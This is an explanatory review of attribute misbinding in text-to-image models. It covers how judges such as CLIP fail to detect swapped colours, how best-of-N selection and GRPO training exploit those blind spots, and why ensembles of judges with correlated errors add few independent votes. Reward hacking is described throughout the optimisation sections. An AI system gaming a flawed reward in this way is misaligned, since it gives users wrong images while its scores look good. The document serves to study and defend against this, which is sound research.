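# Judge ensembles, held-out judges, proximity penalties and human feedback as defences against misbinding in optimised images

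## What misbinding is and how a judge comes to reward it

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Misbinding occurs when the picture contains the objects and attributes the prompt asks for, but with the attributes on the wrong objects. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt for blue curtains and a yellow chair that produces yellow curtains and a blue chair. Colours are the usual test case, but shapes and textures can be misbound too. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes swapping, where two objects exchange colours, from leakage, where a colour ends up on something in the background.

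Checking images by eye is slow and expensive, so developers leave most of it to a second model, a judge, which scores an image for a given prompt or passes or fails it. Some judges only rank finished generators. Others choose which images a user sees or supply the signal on which a generator trains, so their mistakes affect the resulting images. A false pass occurs when a judge accepts an image that people call wrong. Misbound images are likely to be false passes because many judges are much better at detecting that red, blue, a cube and a sphere are present than at detecting which colour belongs to which shape.

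### A prompt as a bag of words

Suppose a judge is a bag-of-words model, which reduces the prompt to an unordered list of words (red, cube, blue, sphere) and the image to a similar list of its contents. The correct image, with a red cube and a blue sphere, produces the same list as the swapped image, with a blue cube and a red sphere, so any score based on these lists is the same for both images.

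Blindness on the text side alone is enough to do the damage. The standard case is CLIP, a model from OpenAI with two separate networks: an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, defines the binding margin of an image as its score with the correct caption minus its score with the swapped one:

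$$M = \langle \mathbf{i}(I),\ \mathbf{t}(c) - \mathbf{t}(c') \rangle$$

Here **i** and **t** are the image and text encoders, *I* is the image, *c* the correct caption and *c′* the swapped one. If the text embedding depends only on which words occur, then **t**(*c*) = **t**(*c′*) and the margin is zero, however good the image encoder is. A judge with such a text encoder ranks two generated images the same way for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", so its ranking is right for one prompt and wrong for the other.

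In practice, CLIP is nearly blind in this sense. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on computer-rendered scenes with two coloured objects. For each scene, CLIP scored a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Guessing would favour the correct caption 50% of the time. CLIP favoured it 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 51% and 50% of the time on PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two sets of coloured animals.

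More surprisingly, CLIP's image and text embeddings both appear to retain which colour belongs to which object, so the failure seems to lie elsewhere. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and trained linear probes on the embeddings. These are simple classifiers that draw flat boundaries through the embedding space. Each probe had to name the colour of one object, such as the cube, from the embedding of a whole two-object scene. On combinations held back from training, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time from image embeddings and 99% to 100% from text embeddings, where chance was 12% on two of the datasets and 25% on the third. As a check, the researchers trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached only 66% for CLEVR images and 85% for text, so CLIP's high figures are not just a by-product of its embeddings having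 many dimensions.

A second experiment used a task from the psychology of vision. Each image shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain a single red sphere, which shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while matching the same images to captions did no better than chance. Crowding did weaken the signal in the colour-naming task, where accuracy from image embeddings fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

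So each encoder holds the binding information, and the comparison between them loses it. If that is right, a small correction to the comparison should recover it. Koishigarina and colleagues' method, LABCLIP, leaves CLIP unchanged but multiplies the text embedding by a single learned matrix before computing the score. They trained the matrix, which has about 590,000 parameters, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. In test scenes, accuracy in choosing the correct caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. Retraining all 428 million parameters of CLIP raised accuracy to 100%.

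The gains were smaller on photographs. LABCLIP raised accuracy from CLIP's 63% to 69% on the attribute test of ARO, a benchmark of rearranged captions, and from 62% to 74% on the swap items of a similar benchmark, SugarCrepe. Without the exchanged captions in training, ARO accuracy was only 64%. LABCLIP is also slightly worse than CLIP at classifying pictures of single objects. The repair is good evidence about the cause of the fault, but weaker evidence that a patched CLIP would be a reliable judge.

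### Why training leaves the fault in place

CLIP learned from captioned images, by scoring each image's own caption above captions belonging to other images. Those other captions nearly always contain different words, so recognising words is enough to win. Lo calculates how little is left over for binding, using a simplified training loss with one wrong caption per image. Let π be the share of comparisons in which the wrong caption is a swapped copy of the right one, and π′ the share in which an unrelated caption happens to use the same words. Removing all sensitivity to pairing from a scorer then raises its loss by at most

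$$(\pi + \pi')\log 2$$

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as captions with different words become easier to tell apart. In data from the web both shares are close to zero. Even a scorer that binds every attribute backwards would pay almost nothing for it.

Text encoders could place colour-swapped captions much further apart than they do. Lo measured 18 encoders in actual use and found that the distances between such captions were only 25% to 35% of what the geometry would allow. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to a sum of one vector per object, which explains why probes can read off the colours. But the rule that turns "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube is irregular and seems to differ from one combination to the next, so the image and text encoders are unlikely to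 share a rule for combinations they were not trained on. When the researchers trained small two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes with enough combinations, the models did learn a regular rule and applied it to new objects. Current judges' failure to detect misbinding therefore seems to come from their training data and objective, and a differently trained judge need not share it.

### The families of judge

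Most judges are built on a handful of existing models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) groups judges by the model they are built on.

CLIP is the most common base for these judges. CLIPScore is the similarity CLIP computes between prompt and image. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models trained further on people's choices between images, so each is a preference reward when a generator trains on it. The aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, it doesn't take the prompt as input, so it cannot detect misbinding.

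A second group of judges uses BLIP, another vision-language model. ImageReward, also a preference reward, uses BLIP's cross-attention, which lets text and image features influence one another before the score is computed. BLIP-VQA instead uses BLIP's answers to questions about the image. For "a green bench and a red car", the questions are "a green bench?" and "a red car?", posed separately, and the score is the product of the two probabilities of "yes".

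Some newer judges are built on multimodal language models, which take in images and produce text. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore, the probability that such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the full prompt. UnifiedReward is a multimodal language model trained further to write out scores directly. The last family of judges checks objects individually instead of judging the image as a whole. An object detector finds the cube and the sphere, and a classifier names the colour of each.

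The table compares seven of these judges. Each item in the Winoground test has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the group score counts the items where a judge gets every match right. People score 85.5 and random scoring gives 16.7. The last column comes from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), which compared judges' scores with human ratings of images made from a set of prompts, including two-object colour prompts. A value of 1 means the judge and the human raters ranked the images in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

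| Judge | Base | Winoground group score (Lin and colleagues) | Rank correlation with people, colour prompts (Kasaei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | CLIP, tuned on preferences | 6.8 | 0.26 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, tuned on preferences | 4.0 | 0.22 (first version of HPS) |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP image features only | not tested | 0.06 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, tuned on preferences | 12.8 | 0.58 |
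| BLIP-VQA | BLIP | not tested | 0.61 |
| VQAScore | multimodal language model | 46.0 | 0.68 |

Three CLIP judges and ImageReward fall below random scoring on Winoground. A judge that prefers the same image regardless of the caption fails the item every time, while random scoring sometimes gets it right. Training on human preferences did not help the CLIP judges here, since PickScore and HPSv2 score below plain CLIPScore on both measures. Winoground covers much more than attributes, and the images behind the last column come from old generators, namely Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods built on them. Still, the CLIP judges score well below VQAScore in both columns.

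Splitting the prompt into yes/no questions and counting how many an image satisfies is an obvious way to make a judge attend to each pair. Used in training, such a judge is a checklist reward. The evidence on it is mixed. In the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues, the best judge for colour, which scored 0.77, asks about each object with its attribute. But on Winoground's more complicated sentences, Lin and colleagues found that a method of this sort scored 9.8, while the same underlying model scored 46.0 when asked about the whole prompt. They also found that LLaVA-1.5, a popular model, leaned towards "Yes" on 80% of the generated questions whose right answer was "No". CLIP can also get short phrases wrong. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car for which CLIP scores "blue vintage car" above "green vintage car".

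Judges from different families in the table may make some of the same errors because they can share CLIP components. The best VQAScore model gets its visual input from a CLIP encoder, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-based encoders are common in multimodal language models. Detector-based judges may also use CLIP to name colours.

### Two ways of optimising against a judge

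Best-of-N is the simpler method and leaves the generator unchanged. The generator draws N images for a prompt from different random starting points, a judge (the picker) scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Kasaei and colleagues describe one such method, ImageSelect, which uses ImageReward as its picker.

Reinforcement learning does change the generator. It starts from an untuned base model and uses the judge's score as a reward, adjusting the model so that rewarded images become more likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was first developed for training language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow-matching generators, the type behind many current image models. These normally follow a fixed path from their starting noise to the picture, so *Flow-GRPO* added randomness at every step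 to give the training different paths to compare. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in research on the method since mid-2025, including work on video, speech and 3D models.

For each prompt *c* the generator draws a group of *G* images. Image *i* receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x_i, c) - \mathrm{mean}\{R(x_1, c), \dots, R(x_G, c)\}}{\mathrm{std}\{R(x_1, c), \dots, R(x_G, c)\}}$$

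where *R* is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. Training makes the steps that led to images above the group's mean more probable and the steps behind the others less so. Take a group of four with rewards 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation about 0.33, and the advantages are roughly +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. If one of the two images at 0.9 has its colours swapped, training reinforces it exactly as strongly as the correct one.

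The division also stretches a group whose rewards all lie between 0.90 and 0.92 to the same scale as one that runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so when a judge barely separates the candidates, it magnifies the judge's small random errors. Kasaei and colleagues found that scores from question-answering judges often cluster near the maximum, which is where this would happen.

Both methods find a judge's errors much faster than random sampling does, because both search for high-scoring images, and these include the ones the judge overrates. Suppose 2% of a generator's images for a prompt are misbound in a way that the judge scores above everything else. Someone inspecting random images would find about one in fifty and might conclude that the judge is reliable. Best-of-100 has an 87% chance of generating at least one such image, and whenever it does, it selects one. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection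 over many rounds, each time sampling from a generator that earlier rounds have already pushed towards the error.

A judge that cannot detect binding errors can increase misbinding even if it does not favour the wrong version. Suppose 20% of images are correct, 10% are swapped and 70% lack an object or a colour. With twenty candidates, the picker almost always finds an image with everything present, but it cannot distinguish correct images from swapped ones, so about 67% of the chosen images are correct and 33% are swapped. Accuracy and misbinding have both more than tripled. An experiment that reports only accuracy would make this look like a success, although the share of misbound images among those with all the right parts is still one third.

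Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. Hong and colleagues define it similarly, as optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. The blind picker in the last example does not quite fit that definition because its images improve on average, so a general test for reward hacking can miss it.

### GenEval and T2I-CompBench

Most measurements of binding come from two benchmarks. GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, has 553 short prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding. The binding task has 100 prompts of the form "a photo of a red A and a blue B". A detector locates each object, the program crops the image to it and paints the background grey, and CLIP then picks the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. Cropping matters because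 CLIP has trouble with binding when several objects share a picture, and here it is given only one at a time.

Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. Its judgements matched the annotators' 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type and clip art caused errors.

In 2023 the best generator passed 35% of the binding images. Liu and colleagues raised a model from 52% to 86% by using GenEval itself as the reward, and *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports 95% across all six tasks with the same kind of training. At that level the detector's own mistakes matter a lot. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct.

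T2I-CompBench is larger and its prompts are more varied. The enlarged version by Huang and colleagues, T2I-CompBench++, has 1,000 prompts in each of eight categories and reserves 300 per category for testing. The colour, shape and texture categories concern binding, and their judge is BLIP-VQA, which uses one question per object. A detector scores positions and counts. The score for complex prompts is the average of the CLIPScore, BLIP-VQA and detector scores.

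Both benchmarks' headline figures penalise missing objects as well as misbinding, so neither is a misbinding rate. An image of a red cube with no sphere fails GenEval's binding task, as does one with the colours swapped, and BLIP-VQA gives both a low score if it answers its questions correctly. A generator can therefore improve on either test by leaving out fewer objects, without changing how it pairs colours with the objects it draws.

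### Four defences

Researchers have tried four defences against judges that reward wrong images. A judge ensemble combines the scores, ranks or verdicts of several judges, so that an error is rewarded only if all or most of them miss it. It doesn't help with kinds of error that every judge accepts. A held-out judge, which is not used to train the generator or pick its images, tests whether an improvement holds beyond the scores being optimised. A proximity penalty, usually a KL penalty, adds a penalty during training that grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the base model. Human feedback uses people's votes or labels to train and correct the judges or to audit the images they accept.

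## How many independent votes a panel of vision-language models carries

A judge ensemble helps less the more often its members accept the same wrong images. Error correlation measures how strongly two models tend to fail together. It is 1 when they fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their failures are independent.

Nearly all the measurements of error correlation come from question answering or text, not from scoring generated images. They show how often the kinds of models used as judges fail together, but not how often such judges accept the same misbound picture.

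### Seventeen models, about three voters

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families. Models in a family share an architecture and much of their training. Five of the 17 came from the largest family, Qwen2.5-VL. The questions came from three benchmarks. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the picture, and GQA tests reasoning about objects, their attributes and their relations.

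For each of the 136 pairs of models, Bugaud correlated the two models' scores question by question. On VQAv2 the average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Models from different families therefore tend to fail on the same questions almost as much as models from the same family do.

| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
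| Correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective voters among 17 models | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Accuracy of a weighted vote of all 17 | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Accuracy of a vote by family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |

The effective number of voters is calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which split the variation in the models' scores into separate patterns. If pattern *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the variation, the effective number is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ². It would be 17 if all the patterns were equally large and 1 if a single pattern accounted for all the variation. On VQAv2 the largest pattern accounts for 58% of the variation, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.58², or about 3.

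Part of this correlation may come from the scoring. VQAv2 gives partial credit according to how many of ten annotators gave the same answer, so a question that divides the annotators lowers every model's score. But GQA uses exact matching and has the highest correlations of the three benchmarks, so partial credit cannot be the whole explanation. GQA is also the closest of the three to binding, and the vote of all 17 models did slightly worse on it than the best single model.

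### Voting by family

On 2.5% of VQAv2 questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Bugaud calls these questions "Misleading" and attributes them to large model families outvoting the other models. In ordinary weighted voting, a model with accuracy *p* has weight log(*p*/(1−*p*)). This weight depends only on the model's own accuracy, so five Qwen models that make the same mistake still count as five separate votes.

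Voting by family has two rounds. First, the models in each family vote, with the same weights, to produce one answer per family. Then the eight families vote, each with a weight based on the accuracy of its first-round answers. The five Qwen models now share one vote.

Removing the large family's extra votes raised accuracy on the Misleading questions from 0% to 26%. Accuracy started at zero because Bugaud defined the group as the questions the majority got wrong, so almost any change to the voting rule would have raised it. The best model scored 79% on the same questions, so the change recovered only about a third of the accuracy that the majority vote had lost relative to that model. The remaining errors must be shared across families.

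Voting by family also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where the best model and the majority were both right but some models dissented, because small families with wrong answers gained influence. Overall, it scored 86.57% on VQAv2, against 86.70% for the ordinary vote, and fell further behind on TextVQA, where two of the models are right less than half the time.

Softer corrections worked better. Bugaud divided each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4, and multiplied it by the accuracy of the family's best member. This beat the ordinary vote by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks. A classifier trained on labelled questions to choose among the models' answers gained 0.7 points on VQAv2 and 2.5 on GQA. These gains were possible because at least one model often had the right answer; on VQAv2, this was true for about 99% of questions. But when every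 judge on a pass/fail panel passes a misbound image, a better voting rule can't correct the error, because there is no dissenting verdict to select.

### The formula and its ceiling

A simpler formula converts correlation directly into a number of votes. Suppose *k* judges have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of judges has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

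The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two.

Bugaud's 2.86 is a different measure, and this formula gives a lower count. The VQAv2 correlation averaged over all pairs is about 0.55, so the 17 models are worth 1.75 independent votes. Eight models from eight different families, with a correlation of 0.53, would be worth 1.70. This fits Bugaud's finding that a panel of the best model from each family scored 86.63%, almost the same as all 17.

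Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language models judging text. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time.

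When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Differences in question difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help either. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. Family matters more in some other panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and estimated that 21 judge configurations were equivalent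 to about 2.6 independent votes.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than using one judge, and reduced how far the winning answer's score exceeded its real quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did detectably better than the plain average.

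Two studies suggest that judges also make the same mistakes as one another on generated images. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three vision-language judges which of two images expressed a cultural value more strongly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges agreed with one another at 0.55, but their majority agreed with the human majority at only 0.15. This task is very different from checking the colours of cubes, since the human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.30 and most of the mismatch arose because the judges rarely called two images equal. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) is closer to that kind of check. It found that vision-language judges of different families are lenient towards the same sort of wrong image when a picker has chosen it.

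### When all the judges must agree

A panel can average its judges' scores, or it can apply a stricter rule and accept an image only if every judge passes it. The stricter rule fails when all the judges pass a misbound image, so even a small blind spot that they share can determine how well it works.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 600 are misbound and 400 are correct. Each judge passes 30% of the misbound images and 95% of the correct ones. A single judge accepts 180 misbound and 380 correct images, so misbound images make up 180/560, or 32%, of what it accepts.

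Now suppose that half of each judge's false passes are shared. Then 90 of the misbound images, or 15%, fool every judge. Each judge also passes 90 of the remaining 510, which is a rate of 90/510, or 17.6%, and it does so independently of the other judges. With *k* judges, the number of misbound images that all of them pass is

$$90 + 510 \times 0.176^k$$

Two judges accept 90 + 15.9, or about 106, misbound images. If the judges' mistaken rejections of correct images are independent, they also accept 400 × 0.95² = 361 correct images, so the misbound share is 106/467, or 22.7%. With five judges, the second term shrinks to 0.1, leaving about 90 misbound images, and the number of correct images falls to 400 × 0.95⁵, or about 310. The misbound share is then 22.5%.

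| Judges, all of whom must agree | Misbound images accepted | Correct images accepted | Misbound share | Misbound share if false passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 380 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| 2 | 106 | 361 | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 93 | 343 | 21.3% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 90 | 310 | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 239 | 27.3% | below 0.01% |

If false passes were independent, five judges would let through only 600 × 0.3⁵, or between one and two, misbound images. With the blind spot, the second judge provides almost all the benefit. Adding judges after the third makes the accepted set worse, because each one rejects some correct images but none of the 90 misbound images that every judge passes. If the judges also made the same mistakes on correct images, the misbound share of accepted images would keep falling, but only towards 90/470, or 19%.

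This split between a shared part and an independent part follows a model in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Here the model gives a correlation of 0.41 between any two judges' verdicts on misbound images, about the same as Kohli measured on text. By the formula, five such judges count as 1.9 independent votes.

That number does not determine how often all five judges will be wrong together. Suppose instead that each misbound image has its own chance of fooling a judge, with no image certain to fool them all, and that these chances vary so that *k* judges all pass a fraction 3/(3 + 7*k*) of the misbound images. One judge passes 3/10 and two judges both pass 3/17, or 17.6%, as before, so the correlation is again 0.41. But five judges all pass only 3/38, or 7.9%, and the misbound share falls to 13%. As the panel grows, the fraction of misbound images that get through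 now tends to zero.

Chen proved that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once. Real models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 language models all failed on 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess on harder mathematics and on programming. Anyone relying on unanimous image judges would therefore need to have people label a sample of images and count the misbound ones that every judge passes.

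### Where shared errors come from

Separately built models often get the same questions wrong for what looks like the same reason. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave about 17,000 questions on photographs to small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They counted a model as failing a question only if it answered wrongly all three times. For each pair of models, both failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one failed.

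Another model, GPT-5, then sorted the errors into twelve types. One is attribute binding, in which a model identifies the right things but attaches a colour, material or state to the wrong one. When two models failed the same question, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected, because a question that asks for a count mostly produces counting errors. The results show that current commercial models make binding errors, but the agreement figures pool all twelve types, so they don't measure how often two models make the same binding error.

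One source of shared errors is that models answer without using the relevant part of the picture. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region each question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. The models also tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same questions. When Zhang ranked the questions by sensitivity, the average rank correlation between models was 0.40 overall and 0.37 between models of different families, most of which do not share an image encoder.

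On 83 questions where one of the models was insensitive, simple classifiers trained on each model's image encoder told blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of these questions. As with CLIP and binding, the encoders hold information that does not reach the output, so larger judges built on language models may have a related fault at a later stage.

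Zhang gives six examples in which three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and in which blurring the relevant region changed almost nothing. The errors include missed objects and misread colours. In a panel of judges, such errors would look like strong evidence because the verdicts are unanimous and confident.

Insensitivity to the picture went with more errors on one benchmark and fewer on another. On yes/no questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the questions where it was least sensitive to the picture and on none where it was most sensitive. On a benchmark of fine visual details, it was wrong on 15% where it was least sensitive and 25% where it was most sensitive. The correlation of 0.40 describes insensitivity, so it cannot be used in the formula as an error correlation.

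### Detecting shared errors without labels

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal the errors the judges share. This is a limitation because judges are supposed to make labelling images by hand unnecessary. If every judge overrates a certain kind of image by the same amount, their scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give if the images really were that much better. Disagreement between judges, which some training methods treat as a warning sign, reveals only the errors that the judges do not share.

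Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, get round part of this limit by using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which statement is true. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for their false agreement, the rate at which both accept the false statement. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

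In their illustration, two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The floor certifies only those 6. In the other 4, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Without labels, these shared flips can't be distinguished from cases where both models are correct.

The researchers tested 15 open models on text. The models' bias towards answering "yes" inflated the floor. With that bias removed, the floor covered 30% to 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. Coverage was often lower for classifiers that read a model's internal activations, because training them on both statements of each pair had taught them to be consistent. A more consistent judge contradicts itself less, so the check misses a larger share of its remaining errors.

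The same study helps explain why mixing families achieves so little. If two models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, their rate of false agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both rates are 0.30 and the correlation is 0.41, this gives 0.09 + 0.086 = 0.176, the 17.6% in the worked example. Only the second term depends on the correlation. In one of the study's two comparisons, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In the other, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second judge can therefore reduce false agreement more than a less closely related one.

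The floor measures how common shared errors are, but it cannot find the ones that leave no contradiction. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations, using labelled examples of false agreement. Given a false agreement and a correct one from the same dataset, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

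Paired statements could also be used to test binding, although Gorbett and colleagues did not try them on images. For a picture of one cube and one sphere, a judge could score both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". A bag-of-words judge would pass both, which would reveal the fault. The check would miss a judge that misread the colours and confidently passed only the wrong prompt. It would also need pictures with no extra objects, because an image containing cubes and spheres in both colours satisfies both prompts, so a judge would be right to pass both.

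## Averaging three judges in a search over images

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) directly tests a judge ensemble on generated images. It compares the images three judges picked jointly with those each judge picked alone. The ensemble did best on a benchmark of general prompts, but one of the judges did better alone on T2I-CompBench, which includes tests of binding.

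### Searching over the starting noise

The generator was FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. With this sampler, the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture, so the way to find a better image is to search for better starting noise. Ma and colleagues call the simplest method random search. It applies best-of-N to the starting noise.

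They measured compute in passes through the network, with 30 passes for each candidate image. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, the limit was 2,880 passes, or 96 candidates. On T2I-CompBench, it was 1,920 passes, or 64 candidates, for each of two images per prompt.

The pickers were the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three. The ensemble was less varied than one made of three unrelated models, because the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore are both built on CLIP.

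### How rank averaging can choose a misbound image

The three judges use different scales. Aesthetic scores run from 0 to 10, while a typical CLIPScore here is about 0.7, so adding the raw scores would give the aesthetic predictor far too much influence. The ensemble therefore ranks the candidates by each judge's score, averages the three ranks with equal weight and keeps the image with the best average.

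Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and there are four candidates. The scores below are invented, with ranks in brackets.

| Image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dull | 5.6 (3) | 0.80 (2) | 1.7 (1) | 2.0 |
| Striking, colours swapped | 6.5 (1) | 0.81 (1) | 1.2 (2) | 1.3 |
| Sphere missing | 5.9 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 0.3 (3) | 2.7 |
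| Blurred | 5.1 (4) | 0.66 (4) | −0.5 (4) | 4.0 |

The swapped image wins, although ImageReward puts the correct one first by a clear margin of 0.5. Ranks discard margins, so that lead counts for one place, as does CLIPScore's lead of 0.01 for the swapped image. The 0.01 is probably noise, since CLIPScore barely detects swaps. If CLIPScore had reversed the two images, they would have tied at 1.7. Removing the aesthetic predictor instead would also produce a tie.

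With 64 candidates, the aesthetic predictor can distort the average ranking more. It might rank a plain but correct image 40 places below an attractive misbound one, which would outweigh a difference of one or two places in ImageReward's ranking.

### Opposite results on two benchmarks

On DrawBench, Ma and colleagues graded the images with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model that took no part in the search. It scored each image for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and gave an overall score out of 100.

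| Picker | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | **88.18** |

The grader ranked the ensemble first, but only one of its five criteria concerns the prompt. Over 64 rounds of ensemble search, accuracy to the prompt rose by 4.5 points, originality by 7.8 and emotional resonance by 5.4. Most of the overall gain therefore came from qualities that have little to do with binding.

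T2I-CompBench gave a different order.

| Picker | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | **0.830** | **0.627** | **0.736** | **0.315** | **0.679** | **0.381** |
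| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

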